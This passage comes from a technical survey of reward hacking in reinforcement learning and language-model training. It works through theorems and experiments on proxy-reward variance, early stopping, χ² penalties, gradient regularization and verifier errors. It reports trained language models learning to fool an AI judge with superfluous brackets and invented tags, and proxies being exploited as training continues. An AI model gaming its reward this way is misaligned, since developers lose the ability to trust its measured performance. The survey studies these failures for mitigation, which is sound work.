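which is at most the variance, because π(y)² is never more than π(y). If the proxy gives nearly equal rewards to all the likely outputs, the gradient is small and training is slow, however well the proxy ranks outputs.

Their Theorem 1 extends this to language models that generate text token by token. The time needed to raise any expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the initial variance to the power −1/3. The hardest part of the proof is showing that a small gradient cannot quickly become large, which also requires bounding higher derivatives.

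The theorem holds for any reward function, so it also applies to the negative of the true reward. Training on a proxy with low variance therefore can neither raise nor lower the true return quickly.

A more accurate proxy can be much slower to improve the true return. In Theorem 2, Razin and colleagues construct a proxy that ranks every pair of outputs correctly but takes arbitrarily long to improve the true return. They also construct one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but improves the true return quickly, because it gives a high reward to one good output and low rewards to the rest. Both constructions assume that the policy has a separate logit for each output.

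The same idea shows why no single proxy is best for every initial policy (Theorem 3). Let A and B be two good outputs. One proxy gives 1 to A and −1 to everything else, and the other does the same for B. Each proxy has variance 4p(1 − p), where p is the initial probability of the output it scores 1. This is 0.75 if p is a quarter, but only about 0.000004 if p is one in a million. An initial policy that often produces A and almost never B therefore improves quickly under the first proxy and extremely slowly under the second. The reverse is true for a policy that often produces B and almost never A. All these initial policies have the same true return in the theorem, so the difference does not come from one being more capable.

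In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B using several reward models, and again used ArmoRM as the true reward. They made one proxy by shrinking ArmoRM's rewards by a factor of 1,000 on half the prompts. This preserved every ranking but reduced the variance to 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for five learned reward models. Training on this perfectly accurate proxy raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. Over the first couple of passes through the data, training on some learned proxies even raised the true reward more than training directly on ArmoRM, whose variance was 0.256.

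After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own outputs, and 0.94 with an average of the two. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation for accuracy is weak evidence about reward models in general.

High variance does not guarantee a good result. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every initial policy and produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but not in true reward, because it was too inaccurate.

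A reward model's accuracy can depend on the initial policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that when developers fit a reward model to samples from that policy, they usually add a KL penalty to keep training near the outputs on which the reward model is accurate. In the Pythia experiment, a reward model trained only on the initial policy's outputs ranked 66% of such pairs correctly, compared with 59% for one trained only on other models' outputs.

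### Why long training still finds the exploit

The squared probabilities in the softmax gradient delay the exploit in the three-output example, but they do not prevent it. A numerical solution of gradient flow, with a separate logit for each output, gives roughly the following run:

| Time | Probabilities (worthless, good, exploit) | Proxy return | True return | Product of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
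| 0 | 0.700, 0.290, 0.010 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.084 |
| 4 | 0.274, 0.715, 0.011 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.079 |
| 12 | 0.065, 0.928, 0.007 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.008 |
| 50 | 0.013, 0.983, 0.004 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.0003 |
| 135 | 0.005, 0.991, 0.004 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 305 | 0.012, 0.494, 0.494 | 1.48 | 0.00 | −0.24 |

The true return peaks near 0.99, compared with 0.50 under tilting and 0.79 under best-of-n. The run contains no reversals up to that peak. The good output here corresponds to the mediocre one in the theorem by Shang and colleagues: it has a middling proxy reward and a much higher initial probability than the output the proxy prefers. Stalling slows training on a correct reward, but here it helps by keeping the policy on the good output.

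The policy eventually moves away from the good output. The proxy return in this example equals 1 plus the exploit's probability minus the worthless output's. The policy could stay on the good output forever, with the proxy return approaching 1 from below, only if the worthless output remained more likely than the exploit. But the worthless output's advantage is always negative and the exploit's is always positive, so the first logit keeps falling and the second keeps rising. These changes cannot die out too early, because the gradient keeps moving both logits as long as both outputs keep some fixed probability. At some point the exploit becomes more likely than the worthless output, and the proxy return passes 1. The good output's reward is then below average, so its logit starts to fall.

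The same reasoning applies to any finite number of outputs with different proxy rewards, provided each has its own logit and the gradients are exact. Softmax never gives an output a probability of exactly zero, so the output with the highest proxy reward always contributes to the gradient, and the policy eventually concentrates on it. Shang and colleagues cite general convergence results of this kind. The guaranteed speed of convergence depends on the lowest probability that the output with the highest proxy reward has during training, and a mediocre output can make that probability arbitrarily small.

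Near t = 300, the true return falls from 0.8 to −0.8 in about 15 units of time. The proxy return gives little warning of this fall. It stays within 0.01 of 1 from about t = 50 to t = 230, so a developer could easily conclude that training has finished.

Proposition 2 is uninformative over such a period. When all the rewards are halved to fit the permitted range, by t ≈ 0.25 its bound on the distance between the proxy run and the true run already exceeds 1, the largest possible distance. The true return does not start to fall until t ≈ 135. The bound allows for the exploit growing at the fastest possible rate, whereas in this run its probability falls for most of the first hundred units of time.

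The delay also depends on the proxy giving the good output some reward. If that reward were 0 instead of 1, the policy would not stall on the good output, and the exploit would reach a probability of one half at t ≈ 35. Lowering the reward of a mediocre output makes the policy move faster toward the output the proxy ranks highest, which helps only if that top-ranked output is truly good.

With shared features, a training run may never find the exploit. Shang and colleagues give a case with three outputs in which the features of the best and the mediocre output have a negative inner product, so raising one lowers the other (Proposition 3). From certain initial policies, the expected reward stays below the mediocre output's reward forever, although some parameter settings give the best output a probability arbitrarily close to 1. If the reward is a proxy and its highest-reward output is an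 exploit, training from those initial policies never reaches the exploiting policy, even though the network can represent it.

Language models can also reach the harmful stage quickly. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that under ordinary reinforcement learning the proxy reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps. The true reward peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.190 after one pass through the data and to zero after two. Razin and colleagues warn that the true reward may decline if training on a learned proxy continues long enough, and note that developers commonly stop after a few passes.

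Faster optimizers can shorten the delay. Razin and colleagues mention natural policy gradient as a theoretical remedy for slow training. It rescales each update to account for how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities. This is impractical for large language models because it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for each parameter. When each output has its own logit, natural policy gradient follows the tilted path exactly. In the three-output example it would therefore escape the stall, but the true return would peak at 0.50 instead of 0.99.

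## Limiting training so that no reversal is reached

If training stops before the true return starts to fall, its path contains no reversals. HedgeTune requires true rewards to find that stopping point, such as the best n in best-of-n sampling. The method of Karwowski and colleagues requires only an upper bound on the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward.

### Why the true return can fall after a turn

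The visit counts of all policies form a convex polytope, a region with flat faces and with corners that correspond to deterministic policies. Steepest ascent moves through this region in the direction that raises the proxy return most per unit of distance. That direction is constant inside the region, so the path there is a straight line. When the path reaches a face, some visit count has fallen to zero and cannot fall further, so the path turns and runs along the face. It may turn again at each new face it reaches.

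Return is linear in visit counts, so the true return changes at a constant rate along each straight segment of the path. It rises on the first segment if the directions of steepest ascent for the proxy and true rewards are less than 90 degrees apart. After a turn, the path may be more than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction, in which case the true return falls.

Suppose a system chooses one of three outputs, each with initial probability 1/3, and the proxy rewards are [0, 1, 2]. Because the system makes only one decision, the visit counts equal the probabilities, and the polytope is a triangle.

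| Point on the path | Probabilities | Proxy return | True return if rewards are [0, 1, 1] | True return if rewards are [0, 2, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| turn | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 1.67 | 1 | 1.33 |
| end | 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Steepest ascent first moves probability from the first output to the third. Once the first output has none left, the proxy return can rise only if probability moves from the second output to the third, which lowers the true return under the true rewards [0, 2, 1].

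Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases from one segment to the next (Proposition 3). Later segments therefore point further away from the proxy's direction, which makes the true return more likely to fall.

### The angle condition

Potential shaping changes a reward's numbers without changing how it ranks policies, so the angle between two rewards treated as lists of numbers can be misleading. Karwowski and colleagues therefore project each reward R onto the directions in which visit counts can vary, which gives MR, and measure the angle between the projections. This projected angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. In the earlier two-state example, the original and shaped rewards are about 34 degrees apart as lists but 0 degrees apart after projection. With a single decision, projecting means subtracting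 the average over all outputs, so [0, 1, 2] becomes [−1, 0, 1].

Theorem 1 compares two policies, π_A and π_B, with visit counts F_A and F_B. Let R̂ be the proxy reward. Some true reward within an angle θ of the proxy falls between π_A and π_B if and only if

(J_proxy(π_B) − J_proxy(π_A)) / ‖F_B − F_A‖ < sin θ · ‖MR̂‖.

The left side is the proxy gain per unit of distance. The derivation is short:

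1. Let α be the angle between the step F_B − F_A and the projected proxy. Because return is an inner product, the gain per unit of distance is ‖MR̂‖ cos α.
2. A true reward within θ of the proxy makes an angle of at most α + θ with the step. One can reach this maximum by rotating the proxy away from the step by θ.
3. The true return falls when its angle with the step exceeds 90 degrees. Some candidate true reward therefore falls exactly when α + θ > 90°.
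4. This is the same as cos α < sin θ. Multiplying both sides by ‖MR̂‖ gives the condition.

The theorem holds only for angles up to 90 degrees, although the paper states it for angles up to 180. At θ = 180°, every true reward is a candidate, so there is always one that falls, yet the formula gives a threshold of zero.

If the projected proxy has norm 1 and the bound θ is 30 degrees, training should stop when the gain per unit of distance drops below 0.5. In the three-output example, with the proxy scaled to norm 1, the gain is 1 on the first segment and exactly 0.5 on the second, so a bound of 30 degrees barely allows the whole path. The true reward [0, 1, 1] is 30 degrees from the proxy, and its return stays level on the second segment. The true reward [0, 2, 1] is 60 degrees from the proxy. A bound of 60 degrees raises the threshold to 0.87, so training stops at the end of the first segment,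 where the return under [0, 2, 1] is highest.

The path up to the stopping point is unhackable for every true reward within θ. Each step has a gain at or above the threshold, so no step lowers the return under any of these rewards. The proxy return rises at every step. Of any two policies on the path, the later one therefore has a higher proxy return and a true return at least as high.

Corollary 1 turns this into a stopping rule that keeps the last policy before the first step whose gain per unit of distance is below the threshold. If this gain declines steadily, as it does under steepest ascent, that policy has the best worst-case true return in the sequence. With other optimizers, the rule may stop too early, but it still prevents a fall in true return. The paper's pseudocode reverses the inequality, so it continues while the gain is at or below the threshold. This loop would normally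 end before its first step if it started inside the polytope, where the gain equals ‖MR̂‖.

### What early stopping costs

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in 2023 in small simulated environments: grids of up to 14 by 14 cells, grids with a cliff, trees, and random environments with up to 512 states. They drew pairs of random rewards and blended each pair in ten proportions to get proxies at different distances from the true reward. Exact steepest ascent required too much computation, so they approximated it with two standard methods that make a policy gradually less random.

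True return had fallen in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points. Early stopping eliminated these falls, although numerical errors left 320 points without a result. The average loss of true reward ranged from about 10% in random environments to 44% in the cliff grids. Losses were smaller when θ was small. The rule stops as soon as a single candidate true reward would fall, even if most others would keep rising, so it often loses reward for no benefit. In some runs, however, stopping early increased the final true return.

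These losses occurred even though the researchers knew the true reward and could calculate θ exactly. A developer with only a rough upper bound on θ would have to stop training even earlier.

In this form, the rule would be of little use for a language model, because the projected angle weights every possible answer equally. Suppose a proxy gives a reward of 1 to half of the N possible answers and 0 to the rest. Its projected norm is then √N/2. An update that moves a policy from K equally likely answers to K different ones gains at most √(2K/N) times that norm per unit of distance. When K is a millionth of N, the update passes the test only if θ is below about 0.08 degrees.

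### Measuring the angle under a reference policy

Weighting answers by how often a reference policy produces them avoids this problem. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take this approach. They build on Laidlaw and colleagues, who penalize the χ² divergence between visit counts,

χ² = Σ (F_π − F_ref)² / F_ref,

where the visit counts add up to 1. Liu and colleagues train a policy for the worst true reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. If both rewards have mean 0 and variance 1 under that policy, the worst-case true return is

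r · J_proxy(π) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − J_proxy(π)²).

Karwowski and colleagues had derived an objective of the same form, without the weighting, as an alternative to early stopping (Proposition 4). Here r takes the place of cos θ. The reference policy has a return of 0, so the formula guarantees that a policy with a positive proxy return is no worse than the reference exactly when

J_proxy(π) / √χ² ≥ √(1 − r²).

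This is the angle condition again, with the reference policy as π_A and √χ² as the distance. It rules out a loss relative to the reference, but not reversals between other policies.

The earlier example with a worthless output, a good one and a rare exploit shows the difference. Under the initial policy, the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.80, although their unweighted projected angle is 120 degrees. The threshold √(1 − r²) is about 0.59. On the tilted path, the comparison with the initial policy passes until β ≈ 2.73, where the true return has fallen back to its starting value. Applying the same threshold to each small step instead stops training at β ≈ 1.58, exactly where the true return peaks. The two points coincide because, with only three outputs, the actual true reward is the worst case for its correlation. With more outputs, the rule would usually stop before the peak.

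Liu and colleagues trained policies with nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9, in each of four simulated environments. The range in which the true return beat the reference policy's varied:

| Environment | Values of r that beat the reference policy |
|---|---|
| watering tomatoes | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| traffic control | 0.3 and 0.4 |
| pandemic response | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| glucose control | 0.7 to 0.9 |

In the tomato environment, training with r = 0.1 gave a true return of 0.13, compared with 5.96 for the reference policy, even though in theory setting r too low should only make training too cautious. Optimization error partly explains this. After scaling, the worst-case return is 0 for the reference policy but was negative for every trained policy in these four environments. Training therefore failed to maximize its objective, and the formula did not guarantee any of the improvements in the table.

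Limiting the distance from the reference without considering the proxy gain is less reliable. In the five-output example from Wahi, one method changes the output probabilities only within a fixed budget. The true return rises to 0.603 under the proxy that overrates rare outputs, but a budget of two is enough to reduce it to about 0.042 under the proxy that overrates the most common output. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, some imperfect proxy improves on current performance if the system's capabilities are sufficiently limited, but the theorem does not rule out reversals along the way.

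### Estimating the angle

If the bound on θ is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and Karwowski and colleagues warn that the result may be as bad as it would be without early stopping. In the table of three outputs, a designer who assumes 30 degrees when the true reward is [0, 2, 1] continues training past the turn, and the true return falls from 1.33 to 1.

Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from expert judgements of the true reward. For the weighted version, Liu and colleagues propose scoring a sample of the reference policy's behaviour with both rewards, then computing a confidence interval for their correlation, r. For example, a sample correlation of 0.8 from 100 independent answers gives a 95% interval of about 0.72 to 0.86. Using the lower end of this interval instead of 0.8 raises the stopping threshold from 0.60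 to 0.70.

Such an interval can miss rare exploits. In the example with a worthless output, a good output and an exploit, the exploit has an initial probability of 1%, so a sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of not containing it. The proxy and true rewards agree on the other two outputs, so the correlation in a sample without the exploit would be exactly 1, the estimated angle would be zero, and training would never stop.

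The designer can also refine the proxy during training. Karwowski and colleagues describe an algorithm that obtains a better proxy, with a smaller bound on its angle to the true reward, whenever the current bound is too large to justify the next step. The true return never falls, and the algorithm ends at the best policy for the true reward (Proposition 6). But the proof assumes a source of feedback that can make the angle as small as necessary and always gives a correct bound.

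### Gradient regularization

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, from February 2026, does not require an angle or a stopping point. The method steers training towards policies on which the proxy is more likely to be accurate. If w stands for the network's parameters, it maximizes

J_proxy(w) − λ ‖∇J_proxy(w)‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty favours flat regions, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the proxy return. To apply it, the researchers compute the gradient, take a tiny trial step along it and compute the gradient again. The difference shows how to change the parameters to reduce the gradient's length. In one experiment this raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

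The theoretical argument assumes that similar answers have similar true rewards. If the proxy gives two similar answers very different rewards, it must be wrong about at least one of them. A policy that often produces such pairs therefore has at least some minimum proxy error. Under further assumptions, flat regions contain fewer of these pairs. This reduces one source of error, but the proxy can still be wrong in a flat region. The proof also assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, which does not describe a language model.

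The experiments used Qwen2.5 models. The first row below shows the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 Nano rated the model's answer above a reference answer. The other rows show accuracy on the GSM8K math problems.

| Task and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| following instructions, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| mathematics, rule-based reward, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
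| mathematics, language-model judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| mathematics, language-model judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When a language model acted as judge and there was no penalty, the trained models learned to fool the judge with superfluous brackets and invented tags, even though it could see the correct answer. The gradient grew longer as this began, so its length might serve as one of the early-stopping indicators surveyed in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). In the instruction-following experiments, the researchers stopped every method early according to its win rate during training, so those results do not show what happens if training continues.

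These gains don't rule out reversals along the path. On MATH, a set of harder problems that the researchers grouped by difficulty, accuracy on the hardest group fell from 15.2% at step 250 to 14.3% at step 1,000 without regularization. With regularization, it rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. Even with regularization, accuracy in three of the five groups fell by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points over the last 250 steps, though this may be noise.

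The method can also favour a flat region where the proxy is wrong, as the paper acknowledges, although the researchers did not observe this. The three-output example, with a separate logit for each output, shows how it could happen. Suppose the worthless output has become negligible and the exploit has probability p. The proxy return is 1 + p, and the squared length of the gradient is 2p²(1 − p)². The regularized objective is therefore

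1 + p − 2λp²(1 − p)².

The objective is highest at p = 1, where the policy always chooses the exploit and the gradient is zero. If λ is above about 2.6, it also has a lower peak at a small value of p, where training can settle. At λ = 5, this peak is near p = 0.06. But once p exceeds one half, the penalty pushes the policy towards the exploit.

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* reports a harder test on mathematics problems with a planted loophole. With gradient regularization, the true reward peaked at 0.509, fell to 0.39 after one pass through the data and reached zero after two. The true reward fell faster under ordinary training, so regularization only delayed the collapse.

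The paper's own method restricts the directions in which training can change the parameters. The researchers first train the model briefly on clean examples and find the directions in which its weight matrices change most. During reinforcement learning, they keep only the part of each gradient that lies along the top 1, 5 or 10 of these directions. After two passes, the true reward was between 0.510 and 0.529. Its peaks were slightly higher than the peak in ordinary training, so the method lowered the reachable true reward very little, if at all. With ten directions, the true reward still fell from a peak of 0.541 to 0.510. The researchers call the study preliminary, and it covers one model with 3 billion parameters and one kind of loophole.

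## Random training runs, and approximate and probabilistic definitions

Gradient flow and steepest ascent each follow a single path from a given starting point. In real training, each update uses a random sample of prompts and answers, so two runs with the same proxy and initial policy end at different parameters.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study exact gradient flow in order to leave this noise out. In their setting, a program passes or fails each answer and sometimes passes a wrong one. Let p be the probability that an answer passes, and q the share of passing answers that are wrong. Correct answers then have probability p(1 − q). Their Proposition 3.1 states that a run contains a reversal exactly when, at some moment,

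p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt.

The left side is how much the probability of a correct answer falls because wrong answers make up a larger share of those that pass, and the right side is how much it rises because more answers pass. For example, if p rises from 70% to 72% while q rises from 14% to 18%, the probability of a correct answer falls from about 60% to 59%.

One only needs to check this condition along one curve when there is no noise, but with noise the comparison has to include every policy that a run might produce.

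### How noise can bring reversals back

Suppose noise can push training to any parameter setting in some small region. If the network has few parameters, the corresponding policies need not contain an open set of policies, so Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues might not apply.

The argument from gradients still applies, because it requires only that returns change smoothly and that there is room for a small step in either direction. It therefore works for network parameters as well as action probabilities. If the two gradients are nonzero at some setting and point in different directions, some small change of parameters raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. The region therefore contains a reversal unless the gradients are positively proportional wherever both are nonzero.

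Even a cleaning robot with only two parameters can raise its proxy return while lowering its true return. Suppose the robot never cleans the bedroom, and its parameters are the probabilities of cleaning the attic and the kitchen. Specifying an arbitrary stochastic policy for three rooms takes seven numbers, so this robot can represent only a small subset of those policies. With true reward [1, 1, 1] and proxy [1, 1, 0], the gradients of the true and proxy returns are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Raising the attic's probability by 0.01 and lowering the kitchen's by 0.02 raises the proxy return by 0.01 and lowers the true return by 0.01.

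If the two parameters instead control the attic and the bedroom, and the kitchen's probability is fixed, both gradients are (1, 1). There are no reversals because the parameters cannot affect the kitchen, the only room about which the rewards disagree. Even a network with a single parameter has reversals if raising that parameter increases one return and decreases the other.

Noise can produce a reversal without reaching every setting in the region. Both inequalities in a reversal are strict, so any two policies close enough to the original pair also form a reversal. A run with a fixed number of updates, each based on samples from finite sets of prompts and answers, has only finitely many possible outcomes, so it cannot reach every setting. Theorem 2 can then apply, but it is of little use when the outcomes are very close together.

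The noise doesn't have to move every parameter, either. If it spreads the outcomes over a smooth surface with at least two dimensions, the same argument applies to the slopes of the two returns along that surface. It is unclear whether the noise in real training spreads runs this widely. The reversals may also be tiny or very unlikely, which is a reason to relax the definition.

### Ignoring small reversals

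*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* introduces a tolerance ε for disagreements between world models (Definition 3). The same idea works for rewards. Call a pair of rewards ε-hackable on Π if Π contains policies π and π′ such that

J_true(π) − J_true(π′) > ε and J_proxy(π′) − J_proxy(π) > ε,

and ε-unhackable otherwise. Setting ε = 0 gives back the original definition.

The paper's proof for world models also carries over. Suppose the true and proxy returns differ by at most B for every policy in Π. Adding the two inequalities and regrouping the terms gives

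[J_true(π) − J_proxy(π)] + [J_proxy(π′) − J_true(π′)] > 2ε.

Each bracket is at most B, so ε must be less than B. No reversal can therefore have both gaps larger than B.

If the proxy reward is wrong by at most c per step, the discounted errors add up to at most c/(1 − γ). With c = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, B is 1, which is 1% of the range of returns if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Errors in a world model increase the bound much more because they compound. If the predicted probabilities of next states are off by 0.01 in total variation distance, the corresponding bound in the paper is almost 50.

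Adding a constant to the proxy return does not change how it ranks policies, so B can be half the range of the difference between the two returns. For the robot with true reward [1, 1, 1] and proxy [1, 1, 0], the difference is the probability of cleaning the kitchen, which ranges from 0 to 1, so B = 0.5. This bound cannot be improved, because the two returns rank cleaning the attic half the time and cleaning only the kitchen in opposite orders, with both gaps exactly 0.5.

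This definition measures a reversal by the smaller of its two gaps, so it can miss a large true loss when the proxy gain is small. The proof bounds the sum of the gaps by 2B, so with B = 1, a proxy gain of 0.1 could come with a true loss of 1.9. The nearly deterministic cleaning policies discussed earlier have a proxy gain of 0.05 and a true loss of 0.95, so they do not count as a reversal at ε = 0.1.

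Skalse and colleagues suggest a version that is based only on the gap in true return and would count that loss. With this version, an error bound of B guarantees only that no reversal lowers the true return by more than 2B.

The version with two gaps also depends on the proxy's units. Two world models in the same task share a reward function, so their returns are comparable, but a proxy and a true reward may use different scales. Dividing the proxy by 1,000 changes no ranking, yet it can shrink every proxy gap below ε. Wahi similarly notes that the difference between proxy and true returns is meaningful only if the two rewards have a common scale. Wahi also distinguishes the largest such difference in a policy class from the difference an optimizer encounters and from the largest fall in true return during a run. A bound that holds for every policy may greatly overstate this fall.

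Such a bound may not exist. Laidlaw and colleagues report that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy and the true reward differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. In the traffic simulator, for example, blocking the on-ramp makes the waiting cars' commute times grow without limit.

### Weighting reversals by probability

Nobody appears to have developed in detail the proposal by Skalse and colleagues to weigh reversals by the probability that optimization encounters them.

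The proposal does not specify which probability to measure. One candidate is the chance that a run contains any reversal. In noisy training this may be close to 1, since among thousands of updates some are likely to slightly raise the proxy return and lower the true return. Another candidate is the share of pairs of checkpoints that the two rewards rank in opposite orders, which may be small in the same run. A designer who cares how much true return is lost might instead measure the expected loss.

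In a simple case, one can calculate the chance that two runs form a reversal. Suppose both end near the same parameter setting, displaced from it by small random amounts that are equally likely in every direction. Let α be the angle between the gradients of the two returns at that setting. The returns rank the runs in opposite orders if the displacement from one run to the other has a positive component along one gradient and a negative component along the other. In the plane of the two gradients, these displacements fill two opposite wedges, each with angle α. The chance of a reversal is therefore α/180°, however many parameters there are.

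The softmax example with a worthless output, a good one and a rare exploit gives the following values:

| Time in the noiseless run | Angle between the gradients | Chance that two nearby runs form a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7° | 4% |
| 50 | about 40° | about 22% |
| 135, where the true return peaks | 90° | 50% |

The noiseless run contains no reversals up to t = 135. But a developer who trained several noisy copies and kept the one with the highest proxy return would gain less from doing so as training went on. By the peak, the proxy would be no better than chance at choosing between two nearby copies. The percentages are only illustrative, because real training noise is unlikely to be equally strong in every direction.

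A developer could also estimate the probability by repeating training, but this takes many runs. If none of five independent runs contains a reversal, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of a reversal per run is 45%. After 100 runs without one, the limit is about 3%.

Training runs with the same settings can differ greatly. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model five times with the same KL penalty and compared its answers with those of the base model. The median run won 51.5% of comparisons, but one run hacked the proxy and won only 11.9%. One failure in five runs is consistent with a failure rate anywhere from below 1% to about 72%. In the traffic simulator, five runs with one setting of another penalty had a median true return of −1,350, better than the base policy's −2,280. Their standard deviation was about 30,000, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong.

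Repeating the training is not enough to estimate the probability of a reversal unless someone can also measure the true return. Moya and colleagues prove that the full record of training with an automated checker, including every answer, verdict, parameter and gradient, can have the same distribution whether or not some passing answers are wrong (Proposition 4.1). A monitor that uses only this record cannot distinguish the two cases without other information about which answers are correct. Estimating the probability of a reversal therefore requires independent judgements of at least some answers.

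### Comparing only with a base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues avoid most of these comparisons. They argue that a definition of reward hacking needs to separate reasonable proxies from unrelated rewards. For example, optimizing the negative of the true reward lowers the true return, but nobody would call that reward a proxy. They also want the definition to set a specific level of true return below which a result counts as hacking.

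They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward under the base policy is r > 0 (Definition 4.1). They call it hackable if some policy with the highest possible proxy return has a lower true return than the same base policy (Definition 4.2).

A learned reward model can satisfy the correlation condition. If its mean squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most a tenth of the true reward's variance there, the correlation is at least 0.9 (Lemma A.8).

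Their Theorem 5.1 shows how far a policy can move from the base policy before the guarantee fails. Let G_proxy and G_true be the policy's gains in return over the base policy, each divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. With visit counts that add up to 1, and χ² for the divergence of the new counts from the base policy's,

G_true ≥ (G_proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r.

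The policy must not take any action in a state where the base policy never takes it. The proof has four steps:

1. Shift and scale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. Call the results Z for the true reward and Ẑ for the proxy.
2. Because both means are zero under the base policy, G_proxy − r G_true = Σ (Ẑ − rZ)(F_π − F_base).
3. Multiply and divide each term by √F_base and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The sum is at most √(V χ²), where V is the variance of Ẑ − rZ under the base policy.
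4. This variance is 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². Rearranging gives the theorem.

With a correlation of 0.9 and a divergence of 1, the square root is about 0.44, so the theorem guarantees a gain in true return only if the proxy return rises by more than 0.44 standard deviations.

A language model with one prompt would have a divergence of 1 if it discarded half of the base model's answers, by probability, and doubled the probability of each of the others. Suppose it keeps the answers with the highest proxy rewards, and these rewards have a normal distribution. At a correlation of 0.9, the theorem gives:

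| Share of answers kept | Divergence χ² | Proxy gain | Proxy gain required | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 1/5 | 4 | 1.40 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| 1/10 | 9 | 1.75 | 1.31 | 0.50 |
| 1/100 | 99 | 2.67 | 4.34 | none |

Liu and colleagues derived the exact worst case, which is slightly better, at 0.46 in the first row, but reaches zero at the same point.

The guarantee does not rule out reversals among policies that beat the base policy. For example, going from the best fifth of the answers to the best tenth raises the proxy return but may lower the true return. Laidlaw and colleagues would not call this hacking, because both policies are better than the base. Their definition does give some information about whether the result is good, which Marklund and colleagues found missing from hackability, but a policy that beats a poor base policy can still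 be poor.

### When the correlation bound gives no guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for every correlation r strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which some policy improves both the true and proxy returns but the bound never rises above zero (Lemma A.3). In their construction for r = 0.5, the model can give a good or a bad answer on two-thirds of prompts. A good answer has true and proxy rewards of 1, while a bad one has a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of 0. On the other third, every answer has a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of −1. The base policy gives the good answer half the time.

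A policy that always gives the good answer raises the true return from 0 to 2/3 and the proxy return from 0 to 1/3. The proxy gain is 0.41 standard deviations, less than the 0.71 the theorem requires. But the proxy return is half the true return for every policy, so the two rewards are equivalent. The correlation is low only because the proxy gives low rewards on the second kind of prompt, whatever the model answers. Subtracting each prompt's average reward under the base policy from both rewards raises the correlation to 1 in this example.

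The theorem penalizes increases in rare behaviour much more heavily than a KL limit does. Suppose training raises the probability of an exploit from one in a million to 1% and scales down the probabilities of all other answers by the same factor. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, but the χ² divergence is about 100. At a correlation of 0.9, the proxy reward would have to rise by about 4.4 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement.

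The choice between visit counts and action probabilities also matters when a task has many steps. Suppose a system starts in a good state, has a 1% chance of leaving it at each step, and never returns. With γ = 0.99, it spends about half of its discounted time there. If the chance of leaving rises to 2%, this share falls to about a third, although the action probabilities have changed by only one percentage point. If the proxy reward is higher in the other state, this change increases the proxy return.

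Laidlaw and colleagues use an environment of this kind to prove that penalties on action probabilities alone cannot guarantee an improvement (Theorem A.5). For any penalty from a broad family that includes KL and χ² penalties, they construct an environment and an r-correlated proxy for which some policy raises the penalized objective but lowers the true return. The problem does not arise when a language model's whole answer counts as one action, because limiting action probabilities then also limits visit counts. They expect the two kinds of limit to differ for models trained on multi-turn conversations or tool use.

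### Experiments with penalties on visit counts

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties in four simulated environments and on a language model, for which a larger reward model supplied the true reward. Visit counts are hard to calculate directly, so they trained a second network to distinguish the current policy's behaviour from the base policy's and used its output to estimate the ratio of their visit counts. The table gives the median true return over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method.

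| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visit counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

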